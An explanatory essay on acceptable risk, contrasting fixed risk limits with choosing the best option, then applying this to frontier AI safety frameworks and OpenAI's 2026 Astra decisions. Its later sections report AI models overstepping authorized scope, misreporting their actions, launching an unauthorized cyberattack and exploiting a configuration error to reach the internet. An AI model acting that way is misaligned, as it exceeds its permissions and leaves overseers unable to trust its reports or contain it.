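# Acceptable Risk as a Choice Among Options

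## The question of how safe is safe enough

Acceptable risk is a term from safety regulation, engineering and decision analysis, used when someone has to decide how much danger to leave in place. A drug agency licenses a medicine knowing that it will injure a few of the patients who take it, and a highway department stops adding guard rails when the money runs out or seems better spent elsewhere. More protection is nearly always possible, but it nearly always means giving up something else. People usually summarize the problem as "how safe is safe enough?"

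In 1980 five American researchers argued that there is no fixed number for how much danger a society will tolerate, because the acceptable risk is only the risk that comes with the option judged best in a particular decision. Many people expect there to be such a number, and some have defended fixed numerical limits. The disagreement has recently extended to the most capable AI models.

### The vocabulary of risk

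The word "risk" has several meanings in ordinary English, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes with examples about smoking. It can mean an unwanted event (lung cancer is a risk that smokers run), the cause of such an event (smoking is a health risk), or a probability (the risk that a smoking-related disease will shorten a smoker's life is about 50%).

Safety engineers need a narrower definition of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two international standards. ISO 31000, written for managers of any organisation, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for product safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. A company's chance of losing customers to a rival counts as a risk under ISO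 31000 but not under Guide 51. The debate over acceptable risk has mostly concerned harm to people, so the Guide 51 definition is the useful one.

To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose a dam stands above a village of 300 people and has a one in 10,000 chance each year of bursting and drowning them all. This is a risk in the Guide 51 sense because it combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

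*Expected loss* combines the two by multiplication. If a hazard has several possible outcomes, each with probability *p* and a harm of size *h*, the expected loss is the sum of the products:

expected loss = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + …

The dam has one bad outcome, a failure that would kill 300 people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is 0.03 deaths a year. A road junction that kills one person every 33 years has about the same expected loss. Many people would still rather live with the junction than with the dam, which could kill everyone in the village in one night, but expected loss doesn't reflect that difference.

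*Individual risk* is the chance that a particular person comes to harm. For each villager, it is one in 10,000 a year. *Societal risk* is the harm to the population as a whole, taking into account how many people may die together. For the dam, it is the one-in-10,000 chance of 300 deaths at once. If half the villagers move away, the societal risk falls by half, but the individual risk to those who stay does not change.

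Regulators have had to consider both the risk to each individual and the total number of deaths. A contractor's report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that licenses American reactors, attributes limits on individual risk to the wish that nobody should bear an unfair share of the danger. It puts these limits at roughly one in 100 to one in 1,000 over a lifetime for workers, and from one in 1,000 to one in a million for the public, depending on how many people the hazard is likely to reach. The public range is wide because the same individual risk causes more deaths in a larger population. A lifetime risk of one in 1,000 will most likely kill nobody among fifty neighbours of a plant, but would cause about 10,000 deaths among ten million people.

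*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. If the owner reinforces the dam and the yearly chance of a burst drops to one in 100,000, that chance is the residual risk. American policy on cancer-causing chemicals came to rely on this idea. It was highly protective at first, then moved toward permitting small residual risks, called "safe" or "acceptable" levels.

Finally, a *fixed limit* is a level of risk set in advance that no decision may exceed, whatever the alternatives. For example, a rule might say that no dam may expose anyone to more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death. The reinforced dam would violate this rule whether the next repair cost a thousand dollars or a billion.

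### Regulators in the 1970s

Congress and the American agencies came upon the philosophical question of how safe is safe enough without setting out to answer it. The Cato Institute's *Safety at Any Price* (2002) describes the 1970s as the start of a major wave of health and safety regulation, which grew out of the consumer movement and concerns about the environment. New agencies such as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration carried it out. The article claims that the American economy previously had no safety standards apart from some rules on food and prescription drugs. That is slightly overstated, since federal regulation of radiation dates from 1946, but the scale of regulation did change.

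The new hazards were hard to measure. Nuclear reactors had not been operating long enough for anyone to calculate a rate of large accidents. Illness from an industrial chemical might appear decades after exposure, so officials had to use the effects of high doses on animals to estimate the effects of low doses on people. A new drug might help most patients but harm a few, and no trial had been large enough to reveal the harm.

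The statutes gave officials little help in deciding how much safety to require. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 directed the Environmental Protection Agency to act against chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk", but left the agency to work out how much risk that was. Nuclear law required "adequate protection" of the public, which likewise left regulators to decide how much protection was adequate.

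*Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980) cites estimates that American society spent about $140,000 to save one life through highway construction and about $5 million, some 35 times as much, to save one from death by radiation exposure. On the face of it, moving money from radiation protection to roads would have saved many more people.

These figures need care because the cost per life saved depends on how many deaths a measure is thought to prevent. For low doses of radiation, that number comes from a model, since prevented cancers cannot be counted. Averages are also a poor guide to what the next million dollars would buy. Still, the gap is too large to be explained by rounding. The same contractor's report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed what society seems willing to pay, using evidence from health care, transport, consumer behaviour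 and the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs, and settled on a range of $1.4 million to $2.7 million per life saved. The highway figure is far below that range and the radiation figure well above it. The sums may not all be in dollars of the same year, but adjusting for inflation would not close the gap, because the highway and radiation figures would move in the same direction.

The difference was not necessarily a mistake. People may have reasons to want more protection from radiation than from road accidents, and a single figure per life doesn't reflect those reasons. But the gap does suggest that separate agencies were settling similar questions without much reference to one another. Fischhoff and colleagues thought the lack of an adequate decision method often led to indecision, inconsistency and dissatisfaction. They wanted legislators to write clearer mandates, and government to coordinate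 its handling of different hazards so that one decision could serve as a precedent for the next.

### The 1980 report and its authors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission commissioned the study through Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic were psychologists at Decision Research in Oregon and had studied how people judge uncertain dangers. Ralph Keeney, of the San Francisco firm Woodward-Clyde Consultants, was a prominent decision analyst, though the report criticizes decision analysis. Stephen Derby was at Stanford University.

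Fischhoff and colleagues finished the manuscript in September 1980, and the Commission published it that December. Cambridge University Press published it as a book, *Acceptable Risk*, in 1981 and in paperback in 1984. Its opening chapter is titled "How safe is safe enough?" The book deals mainly with technological hazards, but Fischhoff and colleagues meant the analysis to apply to other risky choices, such as new medical treatments and experimental programmes in criminal justice.

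The authors wrote a critical guide to the ways of reaching a decision, though a nuclear regulator might have hoped for a recommended level of safety. They began with why such decisions are hard. It is often unclear what the decision is about, and crucial facts are missing. The values involved are in dispute, sometimes within a single person's mind. People respond to hazards in ways that planners do not foresee. Finally, nobody has a good way to check whether the decision process was sound, or how far to trust its conclusion.

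Fischhoff and colleagues then sorted the available methods into three families:

- *Professional judgment* leaves the decision on adequate safety to technical experts, who rely on their training, their codes of practice and their experience.
- *Bootstrapping* takes past or existing levels of risk as the standard for new decisions, an idea that the engineer Chauncey Starr had put into numbers in 1969.
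- *Formal analysis* covers cost-benefit analysis and decision analysis, which model the choice and calculate the best option.

They did not think any of the three methods could reliably find the most acceptable option, and they advised using several together. They also denied that the choice of method is neutral or purely technical, because each method covers some parts of the problem and neglects others, and so tends to favour particular interests and solutions. For example, a regulator who leaves the question to engineers has already made a judgement about who should have power.

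### Frontier AI developers and their safety frameworks

Forty-odd years later, a handful of technology companies are in a position similar to that of the 1970s agencies, except that they also create the hazard they judge. A *frontier AI developer* is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, programming and answering scientific questions, because it has learned patterns from very large amounts of data. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the developers mentioned most often.

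The harms that most worry AI developers are rare and large. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists the scenarios that developers most commonly plan for. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, automate attacks on computer systems, or speed up AI research by doing the work of human experts.

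A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy for assessing and reducing such severe risks from its most capable models. METR proposed the idea in 2023, so it is not a neutral source. The first company policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies, and the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number had more than doubled that year. METR says these policies are meant to keep the risks of developing and releasing advanced models "at an acceptable level", which raises the old question of what risk is acceptable.

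Most frameworks are built around *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. The developer first imagines a route to disaster, such as a person with modest training producing a known pathogen. It then works out what a model would have to be able to do to make that route practicable, and tests its models for that ability before release and often during training. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add safeguards, which may be tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run) or restrictions on what users can get it to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls these conditional promises "if-then" commitments.

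OpenAI's framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and Critical if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, safeguards are also required during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Google DeepMind calls its similar thresholds Critical Capability Levels. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies.

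Public authorities have begun to use the same approach. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and describe their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and signatories to the European Union's code of practice are asked to define risk tiers in terms of what a model can do. Regulators have also used a cruder proxy, the amount of computation used to train a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the European figure as 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Even so, according to Bengio and colleagues, most risk management in the field remains voluntary. Company policies also change quickly. METR's comparison quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's *Published company policies* listed version 3.1 by June 2026.

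A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but it does not give the probability that anyone will come to harm. Nor does it set a fixed limit on risk, since a developer may release a model that has crossed it if safeguards reduce the residual risk enough. Developers usually define "enough" in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that methods for assessing these risks are still new and need flexibility. xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely more on numbers, but these are largely scores on tests of the model, which do not directly measure the chance of harm. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, reviewed the industry in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It credited five leading companies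 with fuller frameworks than before, but complained that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and a clear statement of who has the authority to decide.

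## Why acceptability belongs to options and not to risk levels

Fischhoff and colleagues argued at the start of their 1980 report that studying a risk closely isn't enough to find the right number for how much of it is acceptable. The answer also depends on which alternatives people consider, what they value and what they believe. If any of these changes, the answer may change too, even if the danger stays the same. The complaint that a safety policy lacks numbers seems to assume that studying the risk would be enough.

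### The five steps of a decision

Fischhoff and colleagues described a decision as a series of five steps:

1. State the objectives, meaning what the decision is supposed to achieve.
2. List the options, which may include doing nothing.
3. Work out the possible consequences of each option, harmful or otherwise, and how likely they are.
4. Decide how desirable or undesirable those consequences would be.
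5. Compare the options and choose the best.

Risk enters at step three as one kind of consequence among several. For a medicine, the list includes the chance of liver damage, the relief of pain and the price of the pills. No one has to say whether a given chance of liver damage is acceptable by itself. The doctor and patient choose a treatment, and its risk comes with it. That is why the authors defined *acceptable risk* in terms of the best option.

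Strictly speaking, people accept options, not risks. A woman who takes a job on an oil rig accepts the whole job, including the helicopter flights. She would presumably be glad to have the same job without the flights, and if her employer could make them safer for a few dollars and didn't, she would have good reason to complain. Saying that she "accepts the risk" makes it sound as if she has no objection to it.

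Acceptability is also specific to the situation. Fischhoff returned to this point in his essay *Acceptable Risk: A Conceptual Proposal* (1994), using examples from driving. A driver may overtake a slow car because she wants to get home, even though staying behind it is safer. The same driver may put off a late trip until well after the bars close, if waiting is little trouble. Her "acceptable level" of road risk rises in the first case and falls in the second, without any inconsistency. Fischhoff thought people lose sight of the context so easily in ordinary talk that it might be best to avoid the phrase "acceptable level of risk" altogether.

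The risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick (1981) reached much the same view and put it more bluntly in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*: "Considered in isolation, no risk is acceptable!" They argued that a rational person takes a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and should still refuse if the same benefit is available with less risk or if a small expense would reduce the danger. They concluded that the risk of the best option is acceptable and that the risks of all the other options are unacceptable, even if they are smaller.

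That last step seems too strong. If two options are nearly tied, a slightly lower price could make the second-best option the best, and it is odd to say that the price change made its unacceptable risk acceptable. Fischhoff and colleagues spoke of the *most* acceptable option, which leaves room for others that are nearly as good.

### Options K, L and M

An example with invented figures shows how the accepted risk can change. A company has to store a poisonous gas at its plant for thirty years. It has two options, K and L, which differ only in cost and in expected deaths over that time. K costs $10 million and has 8 expected deaths, while L costs $40 million and has 3.

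The expected deaths alone, 8 under K and 3 under L, don't determine which option to choose. L costs $30 million more than K and averts five more deaths, or $6 million per death averted. People who would pay up to $10 million to avert a death will choose L and accept a risk of 3 deaths, while people who would pay only $2 million will choose K and accept 8. The two groups agree about all the facts and accept different risks only because their values differ.

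Suppose an engineer proposes a new option, M, which uses several small tanks instead of one large one. It costs $20 million and leaves 4 expected deaths. The table shows each option's cost plus a charge for the expected deaths, at the two rates just mentioned. The best option has the lowest total.

| Option | Cost | Expected deaths | Total at $10 million per death | Total at $2 million per death |
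|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | $10 million | 8 | $90 million | $26 million |
| L | $40 million | 3 | $70 million | $46 million |
| M | $20 million | 4 | $60 million | $28 million |

The people who had chosen L should now switch to M, which saves $20 million but adds one expected death. The risk they accept rises from 3 expected deaths to 4, although the gas is no more poisonous and they care about safety as much as before. Anyone who took 3 to be this society's acceptable level of risk would wrongly conclude that it had grown careless. The people with the lower rate stay with K. If M had been both cheaper and safer than K and L, both groups would have chosen it.

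*New information* can have the same effect. Suppose tests show that the valves on the small tanks corrode, so that M leaves 7 expected deaths instead of 4. At $10 million per death, M's total rises to $90 million, L is best again, and the accepted risk falls back to 3. Information about cost alone can also change the accepted risk. If the valves are sound but a builder offers to construct L for $25 million, L's total drops to $55 million, it beats M, and the accepted risk falls from 4 expected deaths to 3.

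Some engineers now teach this way of thinking as a starting point. Köhler and Høj, in *Introduction to Acceptance Criteria*, say that acceptance is a decision and that a decision is a choice among alternatives, including the choice between doing something and not doing it. They base the method on the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem, which shows that a person whose preferences among gambles meet certain conditions of consistency will rank them as if by their average value on some scale of desirability, called utility. The theorem doesn't determine the scale. A person who counts a death as $10 million and a person who counts it as $2 million can both meet the conditions, so the mathematics cannot settle which of them is right about the gas.

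### Why risks do not line up on one scale

The storage example is simpler than most cases because it describes each risk with a single number. Kaplan and Garrick doubted that a single number was enough to describe a risk. They used a curve that shows, for each possible amount of damage, the probability of at least that much damage.

The road junction described earlier is far more likely than the dam to cause at least one death, but the dam is more likely to cause at least a hundred, since the junction never kills that many people at once. Their curves therefore cross, and neither risk is simply larger than the other.

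An analyst can turn each curve into a number by giving every level of damage a weight and taking the average. But someone has to choose the weights, which means deciding whether 300 deaths in one night are worse than 300 deaths spread over ten thousand years. Kaplan and Garrick also warned that averaging loses a great deal of information. They wondered whether it would be better to compare the two curves directly and ask whether the safer design is worth the extra money, given what the same money could do for car safety or drinking water. Choosing the weights is a separate difficulty for anyone who wants a universal number, because it requires a value judgement about how to measure a risk before anyone can check whether the risk falls below the limit.

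The Environmental Protection Agency looked for a fixed level of acceptable risk in the 1980s and did not find one. After a court case over vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, the agency believed it had to determine an acceptable risk for each type of source that emitted a pollutant. It surveyed the health risks that Americans face and the standards that government and independent bodies had adopted. As Fischhoff reports, it concluded in 1988 that "no fixed level of risk could be identified as acceptable in all cases". The agency thought acceptability might depend on factors such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether the harm is reversible, and what risks and advantages the alternatives have.

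This agrees with the argument but isn't strong evidence for it, because a survey of standards can show that agencies make different demands without showing that they should. The differences might reflect different options and benefits, as Fischhoff would hope, or the lack of coordination that produced such different spending on roads and radiation.

### Four shortcuts and where they fail

Fischhoff and colleagues examined several popular rules that would have made it unnecessary to go through the five steps every time, and rejected them. Two of those colleagues, Derby and Keeney (1981), repeated the criticism in *Risk Analysis* the next year. They argued that a responsible decision has to address alternatives, objectives, uncertainty and values explicitly, and that many of the "solutions" then in use were inappropriate.

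#### Zero risk

Refusing one risk generally means taking another, which is the problem with the simplest rule, to allow no risk at all. A regulator who bans a drug because of its side effects leaves patients with the disease it treats, and a country that closes its reactors has to get electricity from somewhere else or go without. Fischhoff gives the example of people who risk malnutrition to avoid food with minimal traces of pesticide. He suggests treating this as a mark of unreasonable caution, since the precaution creates a greater risk than it removes.

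Zero risk from a particular source can still be the right choice. If a harmless food colouring works as well as a toxic one and costs the same, there is no reason to accept any risk from the toxic one. But that conclusion comes from comparing the two colourings, and it would not hold if the harmless one spoiled the food.

#### As safe as possible

Another rule is to make everything as safe as possible. In the storage example, this means choosing L, which has the fewest expected deaths. L would still be the choice if it cost $40 billion, because the rule doesn't account for what people give up to get the extra safety. L is probably not the safest possible option either, since the company could add a second wall around the tanks, and then a third. In practice, people stop when the next improvement seems too expensive, so they still make a trade-off but don't state it.

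Engineers often use a more careful phrase, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The word "reasonably" lets them consider cost. Applying ALARP properly means deciding which of the available measures are worth taking, so it is closer to the five steps than to a shortcut.

#### A small maximum probability

A third proposal is to set a fixed limit at a very small probability of harm. For example, a regulator might require that a person who lives at the boundary of a plant for 70 years face no more than a one-in-a-million risk of dying from its emissions. This is probably the most popular of the four rules.

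An invented example shows the problem. Suppose the limit is one expected death a year instead of a probability. Option E leaves 0.9 expected deaths a year and costs $100 million a year. Option F leaves 1.1 and costs $10 million. Only E meets the limit, so the regulator has to insist on it. Choosing E over F averts 0.2 deaths a year for an extra $90 million, or $450 million per death averted. The contractor's report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that society seems willing to pay at most $2.7 million per death averted, less than a hundredth as much. At the average cost that Fischhoff and colleagues quoted for highway construction, $90 million would save more than 600 lives.

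Nobody has promised to spend the $90 million on highways. Fischhoff points out that the money saved by leaving a risk in place typically goes to whoever produces the risk, though some may reach other people indirectly through wages, local investment or taxes. A neighbour of the plant could fairly object that hypothetical guard rails are no use to her. Her objection is a good reason to ask who would get the money, but it does not make $450 million a sensible price for averting one death.

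The example does exaggerate how badly limits perform. If F left fifty expected deaths a year, choosing E would avert each death for less than $2 million, and the regulator would make the same decision by applying the limit or comparing the options. A limit gives a poor result when the cheap option only just exceeds it. It is often hard to know whether an option exceeds the limit because, as Fischhoff notes, estimates of risks and benefits often carry considerable uncertainty about both the measures and the models. The difference between 0.9 and 1.1 could easily come from one analyst's choice of model.

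A risk limit also gives a company no reason to reduce a risk that already meets it. Suppose that for another $1 million a year the company could reduce E's expected deaths from 0.9 to 0.1. This would cost $1.25 million per death averted, which is cheap even by the contractor's standards, but the limit doesn't require it. Some people defend a very low limit by arguing that most of us ignore tiny risks anyway. Fischhoff replies that they have not established whether people don't care about the risks they seem to ignore. People may never have heard of these risks, or may see nothing they could do about them.

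#### A fixed price per life saved

The last proposal is to set a price for saving a life and adopt every safety measure that saves lives for less. This is the best of the four because it at least requires someone to compare what different measures cost and achieve. It would also have reduced the 35-fold difference between highway and radiation spending. The table for K, L and M used a price per death in this way.

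The single price worked there because the options differed only in cost and expected deaths. Most real options differ in other ways too. A measure that costs $3 million and prevents one death would fail a test set at $2.7 million per death, even if it also prevented fifty serious injuries. One could add prices for injuries, anxiety and damage to rivers, but that would replace the single price with a full analysis of the decision.

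People may also have reasons to pay more to prevent some deaths than others. Fischhoff compares a middle-aged worker who chooses to live by the factory gate, for the cheap housing and short commute, with a child whose parents could not afford to move when the factory arrived next door. Both may face the same chance of death, but the worker chose the risk and gets something in return, unlike the child. Surveys have found that the public wants more protection from risks that are involuntary, unfamiliar or dreaded. Fischhoff does not assume that the public is right about all of these. He calls it a matter of regulatory philosophy whether the government should follow such preferences, and setting one price for every life assumes that it should not.

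### How far the argument goes

The argument establishes that no universal level of acceptable risk follows from risk alone. In the storage example, people chose an option with 3 expected deaths, then rejected it for one with 4, although the estimates for K and L had not changed. To predict either choice, someone would have needed to know not only the risks but also what the options cost and how much the people deciding would pay for safety.

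Limits may still be useful. A government could accept the whole argument and still choose the best option from those with no more than five expected deaths. This would sometimes rule out a better option, but the government might have good reasons to accept that loss. Defenders of limits usually argue on ethical grounds that nobody should have to face more than a certain risk, whatever it costs to prevent. Aven (2007), in *On the Ethical Justification for the Use of Risk Acceptance Criteria*, argues that this position depends on some critical assumptions, such as that low accident risk is valuable in itself. Such a limit needs a separate justification, because measuring the risk cannot provide one.

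Fischhoff and colleagues said that people need not adopt even the best option on offer if the process that produced it was inadequate. Suppose the company had drawn up the list of storage methods by itself and left out making the gas only as it was needed. L might still be the best of the methods listed, but the neighbours could reasonably refuse it and ask for a longer list.

This caveat also helps with an objection to the definition. If acceptable risk is whatever comes with the best option, it seems impossible to say that the best option was unacceptable, yet people often say this. A patient with two terrible treatments to choose from may take the less terrible one without thinking its risks acceptable in any ordinary sense. The definition is about what it makes sense to choose, and it does not require the patient to be content with the choice. According to Fischhoff, Britain's Health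 and Safety Executive calls such a risk "tolerable", meaning that people accept it until they can find a better trade-off.

A more serious difficulty is that the best option for a society may be a bad one for some of its members. When the company switches from L to M, it saves $20 million, but the additional expected death will be among its workers or neighbours. Society-wide totals don't show who gains and who loses. In his 1994 essay, Fischhoff proposed a stricter test, that a technology has an acceptable level of risk only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. An option with the best total can fail this test because a few people lose by it. The test still requires a judgement about trade-offs, and Fischhoff remained opposed to a single level of acceptable risk for all technologies.

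Fischhoff admitted that nobody could apply this test literally. There are too many people and technologies to ask everyone about everything, and anyone whose consent was essential could hold out for an enormous payment. He suggested that a sample of ordinary citizens, given time to think and help understanding the issues, should work out general standards that reflect "reasonable" attitudes to risk and leave out extreme ones. Even this weaker test might be impossible to pass. If every way of storing the gas leaves some neighbour worse off, the company still has to put the gas somewhere or stop using it, and other people may lose their jobs if it stops. Fischhoff therefore treated the result as a presumption that people could challenge. The backers of a technology that failed the test would have to offer a better bargain to the people who lost by it, or explain why it deserved an exception.

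## How the list of options and consequences shapes the answer

If acceptable risk is the risk that comes with the best option, whoever lists the options has much of the power over the result. The neighbours in the gas example had a reasonable complaint, because the company had drawn up the list of storage methods by itself. A board choosing from that list could pick among three kinds of tank but couldn't decide to do without the gas.

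Fischhoff and colleagues paid close attention to *problem definition*, the choice of which options, consequences and uncertainties to consider. An analyst can calculate correctly and still recommend a poor option if nobody listed a better one.

### Drawing the boundaries of the problem

Someone first has to decide how much of a hazard to consider at once. Suppose a factory emits twenty chemicals, each of which gives a neighbour a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of cancer. A regulator who assesses the chemicals one at a time may regulate none of them, because each risk is tiny. If the regulator considers the whole factory instead, the combined risk is about one in 50,000, and the regulator may notice that a single filter would remove most of it. Defining the hazard very broadly can also mislead. Anyone who weighs the risks of the entire chemical industry against its benefits will probably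 approve of the industry, and may overlook one solvent that is dangerous and easy to replace.

The list of consequences matters just as much. Suppose a government is comparing two pesticides. Residues of the first on food cause five expected deaths a year among consumers, and residues of the second cause one. If the analysis counts only consumer deaths, the second is better. But the second is also far more poisonous to handle and kills ten farmworkers a year, while the first kills none. Counting the farmworkers reverses the choice. Analyses often leave out harms that are harder to count, such as anxiety or damage to a river, which has the same effect on the totals as giving them a value of zero.

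The options considered depend partly on who draws up the list. A town worried about drownings in an old quarry could drain it, fence it, post a lifeguard or teach the local children to swim. If the town gives the problem to the department that builds fences, the list will probably include only different kinds of fence.

Finally, the answer depends on the *default*, which is what happens if nobody reaches a decision. Under American law in the late 1970s, a new drug stayed off the market until the Food and Drug Administration approved it, while an industrial chemical already in use stayed in use until the Environmental Protection Agency acted against it. The same doubts about safety could therefore keep the drug out of pharmacies and leave the chemical in factories. People who prefer the default have little reason to hurry and can delay a decision by asking for more studies.

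### How options disappear

Fischhoff and colleagues described several ways an option can be excluded before anyone compares it with the others. In the simplest, the agenda covers only how to proceed, such as where to build a plant and how tall to make the chimney, and leaves out whether to build it at all.

In 1974 the Canadian government appointed a judge, Thomas Berger, to hold an inquiry into a proposed gas pipeline through the Mackenzie Valley in the Northwest Territories. It asked him what terms and conditions to impose if it granted a right-of-way. A judge who read these instructions literally might have advised only on matters such as how to bury the pipe. Berger read them broadly, held hearings in villages across the region, and in 1977 recommended a ten-year delay so that the government could first settle native land claims.

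An option can also be left off the list because nobody has researched it. Without a cost estimate or a safety record, it looks speculative beside an option that has both. Heavy investment in a competing option widens the gap. By the 1970s, the American government had spent far more on nuclear power research than on solar. A utility comparing the two would have found trained engineers, suppliers and years of operating experience for nuclear power, but very little for solar. The comparison may have been accurate, but it partly reflected earlier research spending.

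Economists advise people to ignore *sunk costs*, meaning money already spent that nobody can recover, but early spending can still change which option is best. Suppose a dam would cost $100 million and bring benefits worth $60 million, so nobody should start it. Once the builder has spent $50 million, finishing the dam costs only another $50 million and still brings $60 million in benefits, so it is worth finishing. A builder who starts before anyone has compared the alternatives can therefore make a bad project worth completing.

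The Tellico Dam in Tennessee failed even this lenient test. In 1978 the Supreme Court halted the project to protect the snail darter, a small fish, although the dam was nearly complete and Congress had spent more than $100 million on it. A committee of senior officials then compared the benefits with only the remaining costs, including the value of the farmland that the reservoir would flood, and concluded that the dam wasn't worth finishing. Congress exempted the dam from the Endangered Species Act in 1979 anyway, and the reservoir soon flooded the valley.

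### The options for GPT-6 Astra

A developer that has trained a frontier model has at least five options. It can release the model in full, release it with some capabilities restricted, keep it for internal use, delay it or cancel it. It can no longer choose not to train the model, and the cost of training is sunk. OpenAI faced this choice twice in autumn 2026.

On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Under the company's framework, it would now by default hold the model back until the safeguards were strong enough, and OpenAI itself would judge when they were. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company was pausing parts of its work on Astra but "would eventually release it". If that was the plan, the options under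 consideration were all ways of releasing the model, with only the timing and terms still open.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for its latest models intended for release. The company held back its largest planned training run for longer. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored.

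On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and announced a restricted release. Most users would get Astra without its most advanced cyber capabilities. A small group of testers would get those capabilities first, and OpenAI would later extend access for defensive work. The company acknowledged that its safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems.

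The restrictions also left some risk. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had to rely on its other safeguards for the remaining 8.5%.

OpenAI gave reasons in *Path to Astra* for the delay and the restrictions, but it did not discuss cancelling the model or keeping it for internal use. It may have considered both in private, so outsiders can't tell whether the restricted release was the best of five options or of only two.

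Whether internal use is a safe fallback depends on how broadly one defines the hazard. If the only worry is that criminals will misuse the model, keeping it inside the company removes most of the danger. But OpenAI also worried that a model might take unauthorized actions by itself, which could happen during development as easily as after release. In July, models that OpenAI was testing had planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company, without human direction (Fortune, 2026).

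### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at completing demanding tasks without help, according to *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, an article on the Greek news site Reporter.gr that drew on the Wall Street Journal's report. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from being lazy when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy but more likely to overstep. OpenAI gave up a benefit by cancelling it, but was already selling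 a better-behaved alternative, GPT-6 Astra.

Nobody seems to have publicly discussed a restricted version of GPT-6.1 Astra. A plausible reason is that OpenAI could withhold Astra's advanced hacking skills, which most customers don't need, but a tendency to overstep instructions and misreport the results could show up in almost any task. OpenAI could perhaps have offered the model without access to outside tools, so that it could write but not act. That would have reduced the overstepping more than the misreporting, and it would have removed much of the model's appeal.

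The table shows what OpenAI did or discussed in public.

| Option | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | No, because of the cyber risk | Planned for October, then dropped |
| Restricted release | Chosen | No public discussion found |
| Internal use only | Not discussed in *Path to Astra* | No public discussion found |
| Delay | Several weeks, before release | No; work moved to later models |
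| Cancellation | Not discussed in *Path to Astra* | Chosen |

Later events added to the list of options. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models on September 20, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Rather than stay paused or continue as before, it resumed training on October 1 with the models cut off from the live internet and practising on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. However, OpenAI's own tests had shown that AI agents could sometimes escape such barriers.

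On November 17 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model for complex professional projects. Customers waiting for an improvement on GPT-6 Astra had to wait about seven weeks longer because OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1. Anyone who compared "release" with "cancel" in September, without considering what OpenAI could release in November, would have overestimated the downside of cancelling.

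GPT-6.2 Astra was again a restricted release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that it came with stricter cyber safeguards, which OpenAI warned might interfere with some security research. The model also brought a new consequence to consider because, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI*, it was the first publicly released model that OpenAI had rated High for its ability to speed up AI research.

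### When to stop looking for options

People can always think of another option, so someone who dislikes everything on the list can propose studying one more. If they prefer the default, they may get it simply by prolonging the search. Decision analysts have studied both how to find good options and when to stop looking.

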